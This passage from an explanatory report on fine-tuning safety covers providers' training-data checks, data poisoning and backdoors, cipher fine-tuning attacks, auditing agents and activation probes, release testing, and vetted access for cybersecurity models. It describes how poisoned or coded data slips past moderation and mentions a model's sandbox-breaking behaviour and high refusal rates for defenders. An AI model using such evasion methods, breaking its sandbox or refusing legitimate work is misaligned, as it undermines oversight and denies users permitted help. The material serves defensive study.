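If *p* is 0.01%, or one mistake in 10,000 lines, the provider rejects a harmless file of 10,000 lines 63% of the time.

| Lines in a harmless file | Chance of rejection with one mistake per 10,000 lines | With one mistake per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5.8% | 45.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |

To reject only 1% of harmless 10,000-line files under this rule, a provider would need a classifier that wrongly flags no more than about one line in a million. Allowing a few flags per file is much easier than achieving that accuracy. If the classifier wrongly flagged one line in 10,000, a provider that allowed five flags would reject only about 0.06% of harmless files of that size. But it would also accept a file with five harmful lines.

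The 63% is an illustration, not an estimate of any provider's error rate. Microsoft does not say how many flagged lines it takes to fail a file. OpenAI's rejection message, which several developers have posted, refers to "too many examples" that violate its policies, so OpenAI seems to tolerate some. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but they will cluster in files whose subject matter resembles harmful content. A bakery may never have a false alarm, but the clinic is more likely to, because its file includes messages from patients who wrote that they wanted to die, along with the replies of nurses who handled it well.

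In February 2025, one of Microsoft's customers had a problem of this kind while training a model to classify text. Ayala (2025) describes it in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, an unanswered question on Microsoft's support forum. The job failed with the message "violence (70)", which apparently means that 70 lines were flagged. Ayala's organisation could not delete those lines because the classifier needed to learn from them. The organisation already had approval to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but this did not help because Microsoft keeps the training check separate from any filter settings that a customer has changed.

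If the lines in Ayala's data did describe violence, the classifier identified them correctly. The mistake was to treat violent text in the file as a sign that the model would learn to produce violent text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model only the answers, so when a training example pairs a violent post with the label "violent", the model learns to give the label. A provider could therefore apply a stricter limit to answers than to messages, but it would then need another way to detect messages planted as triggers for hidden behaviour.

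Developers on OpenAI's forum describe similar trouble, though nobody can verify their accounts without the files. They repeatedly complain that a file can pass OpenAI's public moderation tool, the obvious way to screen it in advance, and still fail the fine-tuning check. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer reports running a file through the tool at a very strict setting and getting no flags. OpenAI still refused to train GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models on it, though it had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* reports the same mismatch. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, one developer solved the problem by deleting every example flagged in any category. Another tried this and kept only 6% of the examples, but OpenAI still rejected the file.

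The mismatch also occurs outside OpenAI's service. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes a file that failed Microsoft's check for violence although OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged it. A customer who screens data with one classifier therefore cannot be sure that the data will pass another.

Some developers complain on forums that the check is inconsistent or unexplained. *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* describes OpenAI rejecting data it had accepted in earlier jobs. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a developer reports failing to train a model on SemEval 2018, a public research data set of tweets, many of them political. Another developer asks how anyone with 1,000 examples could tell which one to change. People mostly post on these forums when something has failed, so the threads don't show how often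 the check goes wrong.

There is a reasonable case for telling customers which lines caused the failure. Microsoft's error message has a space for a sample of line numbers, while the OpenAI message that developers quote gives none. However, line numbers show a dishonest customer what to disguise. But unexplained rejections can also reduce safety, because a frustrated customer can take the same file to an open-weight model and train it with no outside check.

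### What a line-by-line check misses

A line-by-line check scores each example separately, but a model learns from all of them together. The earlier formula for the change in refusals makes the difference clear. The training loss *L* is a sum of losses ℓ_*i*, one for each example, so a small training step changes the refusal loss *R* by roughly

Δ*R* ≈ −η Σ ∇*R* · ∇ℓ_*i*

Each term in the sum is one example's contribution. If nearly all the dot products are slightly negative, nearly every example weakens refusals a little, and these small effects can add up to a large one. This would explain how general datasets such as Alpaca can make a model less safe. In that case, removing even the ten worst examples would barely change the result.

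The four categories do not cover some harmful training data, such as insecure code, a polite instruction to double a missed dose, or a list of numbers that carries a misaligned teacher model's traits. Researchers have also passed deliberately harmful data through providers' checks. A provider's acceptance of a file is therefore weak evidence that the data is safe.

The clinic's file could have a serious fault even if every reply in it were right for the patient who received it. Suppose the nurses telephone patients with alarming symptoms and write only to the others. The 600 written replies would contain hundreds of reassurances and hardly any instructions to call an ambulance. A model trained on them might learn to reassure everyone.

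To find a fault like this, someone has to count what the file contains. The clinic could sort the replies by outcome, from home care to an ambulance, and compare the proportions with its records of all patients, including those it telephoned. It could then group the replies by symptom and look for symptoms that are missing or that only one nurse handled. In its transparency note, Microsoft similarly asks customers to make their data relevant, diverse and balanced. It warns that a model can amplify stereotypes in its training data, and that data on too narrow a subject can make the model lose some of its general knowledge.

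Because a provider holds the weights, it could also estimate the sum above before training, using a set of harmful requests and proper refusals, or train a trial copy on part of the file and see whether that copy refuses less often. The estimate would be rough, since the formula holds only for small steps, and a trial run costs money. Microsoft does not describe any such check at the data stage and relies on testing the model after training.

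### Provenance and personal data

Some faults in a training example come from its history and can't be found by reading it. A provenance record states who or what wrote the example, when, on what terms the clinic may use it, and who has edited it since. If a language model wrote the text, the record should name the exact model and any fine-tuning it had undergone, because of the risk of subliminal learning.

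Terms of use matter for model-written text as well. In its transparency note, Microsoft lists writing training data as an intended use of the OpenAI models it hosts, provided customers use the data only to tune other models on Microsoft's services. A clinic that generated examples with one of these models and used them to train a downloaded Qwen model would be outside that intended use, and nobody could tell this from the examples themselves.

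Good records are most useful when something goes wrong. If the clinic discovers that a temporary nurse worked from an outdated dosing table, it can find that nurse's replies, remove them and retrain the model. It also needs to know which version of the file each model trained on. The clinic can easily record this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file.

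Even if the file is clean, the patients may not have consented to this use of their messages. They wrote to the clinic for medical help, and few would have expected their messages to train a model. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation treats health information as a special category, so the clinic would need a specific legal ground to use it, such as the patient's explicit consent. If a patient later withdraws that consent, deleting the message from the file does not change a model already trained on it. The surest remedy is to retrain without the message.

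Removing personal details from the training data reduces the risk that a fine-tuned model will reveal them. Microsoft makes this the customer's responsibility and warns that a poorly tuned model may repeat its training data word for word. It suggests using large and varied data sets to counter this. Software can find most names, addresses and telephone numbers and replace them with neutral stand-ins, but it is less reliable with indirect clues, such as a reply about the village postmistress and her rare blood disorder. Ages need particular care because a child's age helps to identify the child but may also determine the right dose of a medicine.

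SkillsMP's guide lists training data that contains many personal details as a cause of safety blocks at deployment, so a clinic that skips this step might also pay for training and then be unable to use the model.

### How much of the file to read

The clinic can simply read all 600 replies, which takes ten hours at a minute each. A file of 10,000 would take nearly 170 hours, so a larger customer would probably read a random sample. If a file of *N* examples contains *k* bad ones and a reviewer reads *n* of them at random, the chance of missing every bad one is roughly

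(1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

If 40 of the clinic's 600 replies told patients to double a missed dose, a reviewer who read 50 replies at random would miss all 40 only about 3% of the time. If there were just five such replies, the reviewer would miss them all 65% of the time, and would have to read about 270 replies to bring that down to 5%. Random sampling is therefore unreliable for finding rare faults, though it works well for common ones. A better plan for a large file is to read every reply that mentions a dose, a child or chest pain, then sample the rest.

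These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises a bad reply on sight. A receptionist could spot a patient's name but probably not a wrong dose, so the clinic needs medically trained reviewers for at least part of the work. If two nurses read the same sample independently, the clinic could also compare their reviews to see how often competent people disagree about what a good reply is.

Language models can review some of the training data. The SkillsMP guide includes a program that has a model score every example for quality, which is practical even for very large files. Filtering by these scores may remove muddled or irrelevant answers, but in the subliminal learning experiments, a judging model did not stop harmful traits from reaching the student model.

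Reading the training data carefully can improve the model's performance. Microsoft warns in its fine-tuning guide that a model trained on a large amount of unpruned internal data may perform worse than one trained on only the best examples. Businesses may find this a more persuasive reason to read the data than any safety argument.

### Planted examples

In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds examples to teach the model behaviour that its owner does not want. The behaviour may appear all the time or only in response to a trigger in the user's message. A model with such a trigger has a backdoor and can behave normally in every test that leaves the trigger out.

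Li and colleagues note that most research on fine-tuning attacks assumes an attacker who can add training examples but cannot directly access the weights. At a clinic, the attacker could be an employee, a contractor paid to write sample replies, or the unknown author of a public data set. Researchers first used single words as triggers but now also use themes, long passages and changes of language, so a search for odd words would catch only the crudest triggers.

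In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the success of a poisoning attack depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. About 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much data as the smallest. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning experiments. Large data sets may therefore be easier to poison than they seemed when attackers were assumed to need control of a certain share of the data. The main experiments planted a fairly harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger, and it remains uncertain how far the result extends to much larger models or more dangerous behaviour.

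This finding makes it harder to decide how many flagged lines to tolerate. A provider that allowed 1% would accept 6 flagged lines from the clinic and 1,000 from a customer with 100,000 lines, so an attacker could get more bad examples through in a bigger file. Emergent misalignment from insecure code, however, depended on a high share of bad examples. A provider worried about both risks would need one limit on the number of flagged lines and another on their share. Neither limit would stop planted examples that the classifier failed to flag.

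Provenance records are very useful here because an attacker usually has access to only some of the sources. The clinic can compare the contractor's replies with those of its own nurses, look for near-duplicates, and check whether an unusual phrase always comes with the same kind of answer. It can also train a second copy of the model without the contractor's examples and see whether it behaves differently. Limiting who may edit the file and logging every change cost less than any of these checks.

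Some attacks in the research literature work less well than first reported. Earlier work had reported that a backdoor planted in one language carried over almost perfectly to others in larger models. Li and colleagues found no such transfer when they tested models with 1 billion to 4 billion weights. They also found that defences designed for one stage of the process rarely work against attacks at another. Even a clean training file does not protect the clinic against a backdoor that was already in the base model.

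### China's standard for training data

China has set out much of this vetting in a national standard, GB/T 45652-2025, which covers data security in pre-training (a model's first stage of training) and fine-tuning. The government published it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. It sets requirements for how companies collect, prepare and use training data, and describes how assessors should check compliance. Under the standard, a company needs to assess a source before taking data from it, screen the data for illegal and harmful content, and keep records that trace the data to its origin. It also needs a lawful basis for any personal information.

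The "T" in the name marks a recommended standard, which is not binding by itself but is backed by binding rules. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have required companies offering these services to the public to use lawfully sourced data, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. The measures apply to fine-tuning as well as pre-training, so a company cannot avoid them by starting from someone else's model.

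An earlier document from the same standards committee, TC260-003 of February 2024, puts numbers on such requirements. It rules out any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content, and it requires human reviewers to read at least 4,000 randomly chosen examples from the full training data, of which at least 96% must pass. Forty bad replies among 600 would be 6.7%, over the 5% limit if they counted as harmful. They might well not count, because the definition comes from China's rules for online content, which were not written with medical doses in mind.

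A 5% limit can keep out a source that is bad throughout, but it is far too loose to stop a few hundred planted documents in a collection of millions. A requirement to know where the data came from is more useful against poisoning.

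## Testing the fine-tuned model before release

A training file can pass every check and still produce a model that refuses less or gives worse advice, so OpenAI and Microsoft also test each tuned model before the customer can use it. These tests can stop a model that has become openly harmful, but they are much less likely to catch a rare fault, a deliberately hidden behaviour or a mistake that only a nurse would recognise.

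### From trained model to verdict

When the clinic's training job finishes, Microsoft's software simulates conversations with the new model to check whether it produces harmful answers. Microsoft says it tests its base models in the same way, but gives little other detail. Its separate service for testing customers' applications gives some idea of how a simulation can work. There, one version of GPT-4o writes hostile messages and another labels the answers as very low, low, medium or high risk.

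The release test covers the same four categories as the data check. The software measures the rate of harmful answers in each category and compares it with a limit. If a model exceeds any limit, it cannot be deployed, and the clinic receives a message listing the failed categories and suggesting that it review the training data and try again. Microsoft does not charge for the training run. It logs only the verdict, so a clinic that disputes a failure has no transcript to cite.

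OpenAI follows much the same sequence with its 13 categories and tells the customer which ones the model failed. Neither company's description of its test includes the number of conversations or the pass marks, so outsiders cannot calculate how strongly a pass indicates that a model is safe.

Microsoft says in its documentation that customers cannot modify these thresholds and that they are separate from any custom content filter. A clinic therefore faces the same test whether it has permission to relax its self-harm filter or uses an unusually strict one. Microsoft repeated in its April 2026 transparency note that customers cannot change the thresholds. Their separation from custom filters probably still applies, but it is less certain. That statement comes from a page old enough to call GPT-4o and GPT-4 the most advanced models open to tuning, and the fine-tuning guide for Microsoft's newer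 platform mentions safety evaluations but not thresholds.

Fixed limits prevent customers from setting a pass mark that any model would meet. However, they also hold a model for writing crime novels to the same limit on violence as a bakery's model.

### What a clean result can show

Suppose a tuned model gives a harmful answer with probability *p*, and a tester runs *n* independent tests. The chance of seeing no harmful answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate consistent with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

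*p*(max) = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the model produces no harmful drafts in 300 tests, the upper limit on its rate of harmful drafts is about 1%. At that rate, if the clinic receives 300 messages a day, the model could still write three harmful drafts daily.

Rare faults are easy to miss. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 prompts has about a 74% chance of not appearing in 300 tests (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74), yet it would appear about twice a week at the clinic.

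| Tests, all clean | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Chance of missing a fault that appears once in 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. The clinic would learn little more from 300 rewordings of one question than from a single test. Even a random sample of real messages can contain too few of the most important ones. If 2% of the clinic's messages are emergencies, a random sample of 300 contains about six, and six correct answers rule out only failure rates above 39%. The clinic would need to test emergencies separately and in much larger numbers.

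Providers' tests allow some harmful answers, so a model whose true rate of harmful answers is near the limit can pass or fail by chance. If a category has 100 test conversations and a limit of five harmful answers, a model with a true rate of 3% would fail about 8% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% would pass about 18% of the time. A customer who retrained the model repeatedly, with every version at that 8% rate, would have a 63% chance of at least one pass in five attempts. A provider should therefore count failed attempts and look more closely at a model that passes after several failures.

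More tests of the same kind do not help detect a backdoor, because the failure rate on prompts without the trigger may be zero. The tester needs some idea of what to look for, and the training file is the best place to get one.

### Agents that audit a fine-tuning job

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) combined the data check and the model test in one investigation. The auditor was an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps and chooses which software tools to use. This agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, had access to the training file, the original model and the tuned model. It could read individual examples, get a summary of the whole file, put the same question to both models, and run the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had compiled. It could also adapt those requests to a suspicious pattern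 in the file. After around 20 steps, it gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, with reasons.

The researchers prepared eight malicious fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones on OpenAI's service. Ordinary content moderation had not caught any of the malicious files. They audited each job 20 times with each set of tools, so each set was used in 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of harmless ones. When the auditor had all the tools and a score of 9 or more counted as an alarm, it raised an alarm in 56.2% of the audits of malicious jobs and 1% of the audits of harmless ones.

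| What the auditor could use | Malicious jobs detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| The standard harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training file | 23.1% |
| The file, questions and adapted requests | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The detection rate roughly doubled when the auditor could read the training data and then adapt its tests to what it found. This is a good reason for providers to give whoever tests the model access to that data, rather than keep data review and model testing separate.

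However, the exact percentages are unreliable. One combination that left out only the ability to run programs detected just 4.2% at the same false positive rate. This is probably because, with 100 audits of harmless jobs, one or two high scores can shift the alarm threshold a long way. Even if the audits were independent, one false alarm in 100 would be compatible with a true false positive rate as high as 4.7%. The audits covered only five harmless jobs, so the rate for a real provider's customers is even more uncertain.

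Egler and colleagues made the audit more reliable by running it ten times on the same job, then having another agent review the results and investigate further if necessary. Using only the training file and questions to the models, the repeated audits detected 49.4% of malicious jobs in the experiment with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. Running ten audits adds to the cost, which the researchers list among the obstacles to using the method in production.

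Some of the false alarms were partly justified, because the harmless jobs included training on Alpaca, which can accidentally weaken refusals, and training in Kashmiri, after which the model sometimes failed to decline harmful requests. A capable auditor can also coax a harmless model into misbehaving and then blame the fine-tuning. Among the malicious jobs, the auditor had most trouble with subliminal learning, where the training file contains almost no sign of the attack. Newer models may make better auditors than Sonnet 4, but malicious customers can adapt too. Egler and colleagues failed to distract their auditor with misleading training data, though they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

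### Looking inside the tuned model

A provider that holds the weights can also examine the model's activations. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness (CIFR), which covers one kind of misuse, where fine-tuning teaches a model to exchange harmful content in code. Youstra and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct separately on harmless data, such as general questions and protein research, and on data in seven codes. They compared four ways of recognising harmful messages.

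One was OpenAI's moderation classifier. Another was a separate, untouched language model, with instructions to watch for coded messages. The third used the tuned model itself as the judge, which is risky because the customer's data might have trained it to give the wrong verdict. The last was a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations *h* at one layer of the model, after the last fragment of the message. Such a probe usually has the form

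score = σ(*a* · *h* + *b*)

where training sets *a* and *b*, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The provider chooses the score that triggers an alarm.

| Detector | Average detection across seven codes | Detection on its worst code |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier | Under 0.1% | 0% |
| Separate language model | 89.5% | 45.8% |
| The tuned model itself | 96.4% | 87.4% |
| Probe on activations | 99.4% | 96.8% |

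The probe's training data included four of the codes. On the other three, it detected 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of harmful messages, so it had learned something more general than those four codes. The training data had to include some coded examples, because a probe trained only on plain text generalised poorly. The probe adds very little computation, because the model already calculates the activations it uses.

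These percentages are not comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2%, because the probe judged single messages involving one kind of misuse, while the auditor judged whole jobs involving several. The coded part of CIFR also contains only harmful messages, so a detector that flagged everything in code would score perfectly. Youstra and colleagues describe the probe's false positive rates elsewhere as "low to moderate", which could still mean many interruptions on a busy service. They did not test the probe against an attacker who knows about it. They also found signs of harmful content along many independent directions in the activations, and warn that any one probe may miss some of them.

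Probes are mainly useful for monitoring a model in use, but a provider could also run one during the release test. The probe would raise an alarm only if the test messages triggered the hidden behaviour, so the provider would still need an auditor, or some other source of suspicion, to help decide which messages to send.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 50% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which is close to the auditing agent's performance. The expected number of flagged jobs is

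10 × 0.5 + 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 5 + 100 = 105

Only about 5 of the 105 are malicious, or one in 21. Another 5 malicious jobs get through.

A provider that automatically rejected every flagged job would turn away about 100 honest customers to stop 5 dishonest ones. It is better to have a person review each flagged job. At two hours per job, 105 reviews would take 210 hours, which a large provider could manage. Keeping reviewers attentive would be harder, because 20 of every 21 cases would be innocent.

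Catching more of the malicious jobs would help these reviewers little. If the detector caught all 10, only one in 11 of the 110 flagged jobs would be malicious. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would leave about 15 flagged jobs, one in three of them malicious. If the true false positive rate were 4.7%, which the auditing experiment cannot rule out, reviewers would face about 470 false alarms. A provider would have to measure the rate on thousands of ordinary jobs from its own customers before it could plan for human review.

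Reviewers also need options besides approving or rejecting a model. A customer with no malicious intent may still produce a model that refuses too few harmful requests, as happened in some of the auditor's false alarms. The provider could ask that customer to add safety examples and retrain. For the clinic, the contract would have to specify whether a reviewer may read patients' messages, and the reviewer would need the auditor's evidence as well as its score.

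### One tested model, many training runs

The clinic will probably retrain its model as medicines and guidance change. A pass for the current version is weaker evidence about the next one than it might seem, even if the clinic changes only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the training examples.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much chance affects safety scores. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on the Alpaca and Dolly data sets, repeating each job with five random seeds. They saved a checkpoint after every pass through the data, which gave 150 checkpoints including some comparison runs. They then put 440 harmful requests to each one and used another model to judge whether it had complied. Fine-tuning on the original data sets made the models substantially more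 compliant in every case, but by varying amounts. After four passes through Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests between models with otherwise identical data and settings.

Scores also changed when Fraser and colleagues tested the same model again. The cause was temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of each fragment of text. At zero, the model always picks the most probable fragment, but at 0.7, a more realistic setting, it can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Repeated scores varied more for tuned models than for the originals. The clinic should therefore test at the temperature it will use with patients and repeat the test several times.

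Sometimes a training run fails completely. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained models to detect false answers, using 36 recipes 59 times each. They use "recipe" for everything that determines the outcome of training except chance, including the base model, data and settings. They counted a run as failed if its balanced accuracy, which gives true and false answers equal weight, was below 70%. One recipe averaged 88%, but 12 of its 59 runs failed. Most of its other runs scored around 97%, and almost none scored near the average.

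Choi and colleagues propose that whoever trains a model should publish a recipe card with the number of runs, the number of failures, and an upper bound on the failure rate. For *k* failures in *N* runs, the bound *U* is the solution of

Σ C(*N*, *i*) *U*^*i* (1 − *U*)^(*N* − *i*) = δ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *N*, and δ is the accepted risk of setting the bound too low. With no failures and δ at 5%, this is the same calculation as for clean safety tests, with training runs in place of prompts. Showing that a recipe fails at most 10% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes 22 runs without a failure. Getting both the failure rate and the risk of error down to 5% takes 59, and 1% takes 459. Three failures in 59 runs give a bound of 11%, so a recipe with that record would narrowly miss a 10% target although only 5% of its runs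 had failed.

Nobody seems to publish this information now. Choi and colleagues examined the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and none gave a failure rate. Three reported results from more than one run.

Even a good recipe card would not cover the clinic's next data set. One of the recipes, which trains a small model called BERT-base, had no failures in 59 runs when the task was checking answers to questions, but failed in 20 of 29 runs when the researchers applied it to conversations. Reusing a seed offers limited protection for the same reason. Microsoft says that the same seed and settings should reproduce a result except in rare cases, but that doesn't help once the training file has changed.

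These experiments measured accuracy at a narrow task rather than refusals, so their failure rates do not transfer to a clinic's assistant. Twenty-two training runs would also be excessive for a clinic that retrains twice a year and can test each new version in full. Recipe cards make more sense for a company that retrains automatically for hundreds of customers, because the company already sees the failed runs, while each customer sees only one model.

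The provider's own system can also change. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reports that a model failed the safety test although an earlier one, trained with the same data, seed and settings, had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, but didn't explain whether the training or the test had caused the failure. This is one unverified report, but a clinic would be wise to record the date of each test with its result.

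### Tests for the customer's own task

None of the general tests would detect a polite reply that fails to send a patient with chest pain to hospital, the kind of failure that the urgent-care experiment measured. OpenAI's 13 categories include "advice", but OpenAI defines this as advice that breaks its policies, not advice that is medically wrong. The clinic therefore needs its own regression tests, a fixed set of cases that it reruns after every change to find anything that has stopped working.

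OpenAI recommends preparing tests before fine-tuning and holding back examples as varied as the training data. The clinic should add many more emergencies than it sees in a normal week, along with alarming messages that should get a calm answer, such as a parent's question about how much paracetamol is dangerous. Two nurses could agree on an acceptable outcome for each message before they see the model's reply, because a fluent reply may sway their judgement of what is acceptable.

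The base model and the tuned model then answer the same messages under the same conditions. A Microsoft tool compares the two on the customer's test data, using ready-made measures of quality and safety. Those measures can save time, but testers should use the nurses' agreed outcomes to judge whether a medical reply is right.

Comparing the models message by message shows more than comparing their totals. Suppose the base model handles 150 of 200 emergencies correctly and the tuned model handles 140. If the tuned model got 15 wrong that the base model got right, and corrected only 5 of the base model's errors, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The same totals could come from 40 losses and 30 gains, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 28% of the time. In either case, a nurse should read every newly failed emergency, because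 a single pattern, such as missed strokes, could be reason enough to hold back the model.

If the clinic keeps adjusting its training data until the model passes, the test gradually becomes part of the training and the score stops predicting performance on new messages. The clinic can guard against this with a second set of cases that nobody uses until the final decision. It also needs the provider's general test, since a model could respond correctly to every emergency and still help the next user forge a prescription.

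## Controlling who can customise a model and how it is deployed

A tuned model that passes its tests can still do harm if someone misuses it or uses it for a task nobody tested. Providers limit this risk by deciding which customers may change a model or loosen its safeguards, and customers do so by deciding what the model may do and who monitors it. A provider that has confirmed a customer's identity still does not know what the customer intends, so access rules work best alongside monitoring.

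### Separate permissions for separate risks

The clinic needs one permission to use a model and others to fine-tune it, loosen its content filter or switch off abuse monitoring. Fine-tuning can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and loosening the filter weakens the check on each message. Switching off monitoring makes repeated misuse harder to notice, even though the model and filter stay the same.

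As of June 2026, Microsoft let any customer of Azure, its cloud service, use most of its models there without filling in a form. It set extra conditions for models it designated "Limited Access" and for customers who wanted to remove safeguards.

| Permission | Who can have it at Microsoft | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model | Any Azure customer, except for Limited Access models | Nothing |
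| Fine-tune a model | Customers with access to a tunable model, though some options are by invitation | The weights |
| Adjust the filter's severity thresholds | Every customer | How severe a text must be before the filter blocks it |
| Turn the filter partly or fully off | Approved customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme | Some or all harmful text gets past the filter |
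| Modify abuse monitoring | The same group, through a separate application | Microsoft stops storing messages for human review |

The clinic could therefore relax its self-harm threshold without asking anyone, which would let milder messages through, but the most alarming ones might still be blocked. To receive those, it might have to turn off that part of the filter, and it could apply to do so only if it had a Microsoft account team or a place in an eligible programme. The rule has some logic, because an account team can ask questions and follow up. But it may exclude a village clinic that has a stronger reason to apply than a large company that qualifies.

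Separate applications for filters and monitoring make sense because Microsoft has more reason to watch a customer with a loosened filter. If the clinic were approved for both changes, its main remaining protections would be automated review and the model's refusal training. Microsoft says the criteria for turning off monitoring may be stricter for some advanced models.

OpenAI also reduces monitoring only for customers it approves. By default, it keeps logs for up to 30 days, and these may include customers' prompts and the model's answers. Approved customers can have that content left out of the logs, but OpenAI then makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Fine-tuning jobs do not qualify for its "zero data retention" option, so OpenAI would still store some of an approved clinic's data if the clinic trained a model there.

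### Identity checks and vetted users

In 2025, OpenAI announced that organisations would have to verify their identity before using its latest models. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that developers would need to provide government photo ID and proof that they belonged to the organisation. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI was verifying organisations, not each user. After one employee passed the check, OpenAI would still know little about colleagues who shared the account.

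Providers have since gone much further in cybersecurity, where an honest request and a malicious one can be identical. A program's owner and an intruder may both ask a model to find the program's weaknesses, and the model cannot tell them apart if both claim to have permission.

Anthropic deals with this by offering one model in two configurations. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having identical weights. Fable is open to general use, but classifiers block some of its work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. Anthropic released version 5.2 of both in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable 5.2 blocks a request in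 one of these fields, another Anthropic model answers instead.

Security professionals apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Red Team Access and Specialized Access are for organisations, and Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. Anthropic considers what work an applicant does, whether it can confirm the applicant's identity, and whether someone might divert the model's capabilities or compel the applicant to hand over access. It can later narrow or withdraw approval.

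Approval covers an organisation's work on its own code and systems. To do security work for clients, the organisation needs separate approval for a "managed service", in which its own staff run the model and clients receive only a finished report or corrected code. Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products that clients could operate themselves. Without these limits, an approved organisation could pass its access on to people Anthropic had not checked.

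OpenAI's Daybreak programme varies the model weights as well as the safeguards. Its Blue tier gives approved defenders general models with safeguards adapted to their work, while its Red tier provides models that OpenAI has trained specifically for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, a customised version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Users need a further approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI accepts requests to that model only from approved network addresses.

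When reviewing an application, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and what the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals must be at least 18. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must also pass an identity check that includes government ID and protect their accounts with a physical security key. For companies, OpenAI can instead rely on an intake form, formal assurances and a contract addendum.

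### What vetting can and cannot do

The main argument for vetting is that a single set of safeguards serves honest specialists badly. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates on leading models. If a provider loosened its safeguards for everyone, attackers would benefit too. Vetting lets the provider keep safeguards tight by default and loosen them for people who are less likely to be attackers.

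The benefit depends on how well vetting separates the two groups. If *m* is the share of malicious applicants who pass and *h* is the share of honest applicants who pass, then

odds that an approved user is malicious = odds before vetting × *m*/*h*

Suppose one applicant in 100 is malicious, and vetting passes 10% of malicious applicants and 90% of honest ones. Vetting then lowers the odds that an approved applicant is malicious from 1 to 99 to 1 to 891, but it also turns away a tenth of the honest applicants. If attackers can borrow or steal enough identities to raise their pass rate to 50%, the odds fall only to 1 to 178. If malicious and honest applicants pass at the same rate, vetting excludes people without making the approved group any safer. Limiting an option to large customers therefore helps only if they misuse it less often or the provider can supervise them better.

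Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some recent attempts at misuse involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers. Long-lived API keys, the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves, are a particular weakness because anyone who copies one can use it. Anthropic has given Defense Access users until 15 December 2026 to stop using these keys and adopt sign-in methods that resist phishing. These measures make theft harder, but they don't prevent an approved employee from deliberately misusing the model.

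Vetting also goes wrong, as when OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected. It apologised and invited those users to reapply, but did not guarantee approval. Its support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so a wrongly rejected applicant has little recourse. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, even to applicants with good reasons to use it.

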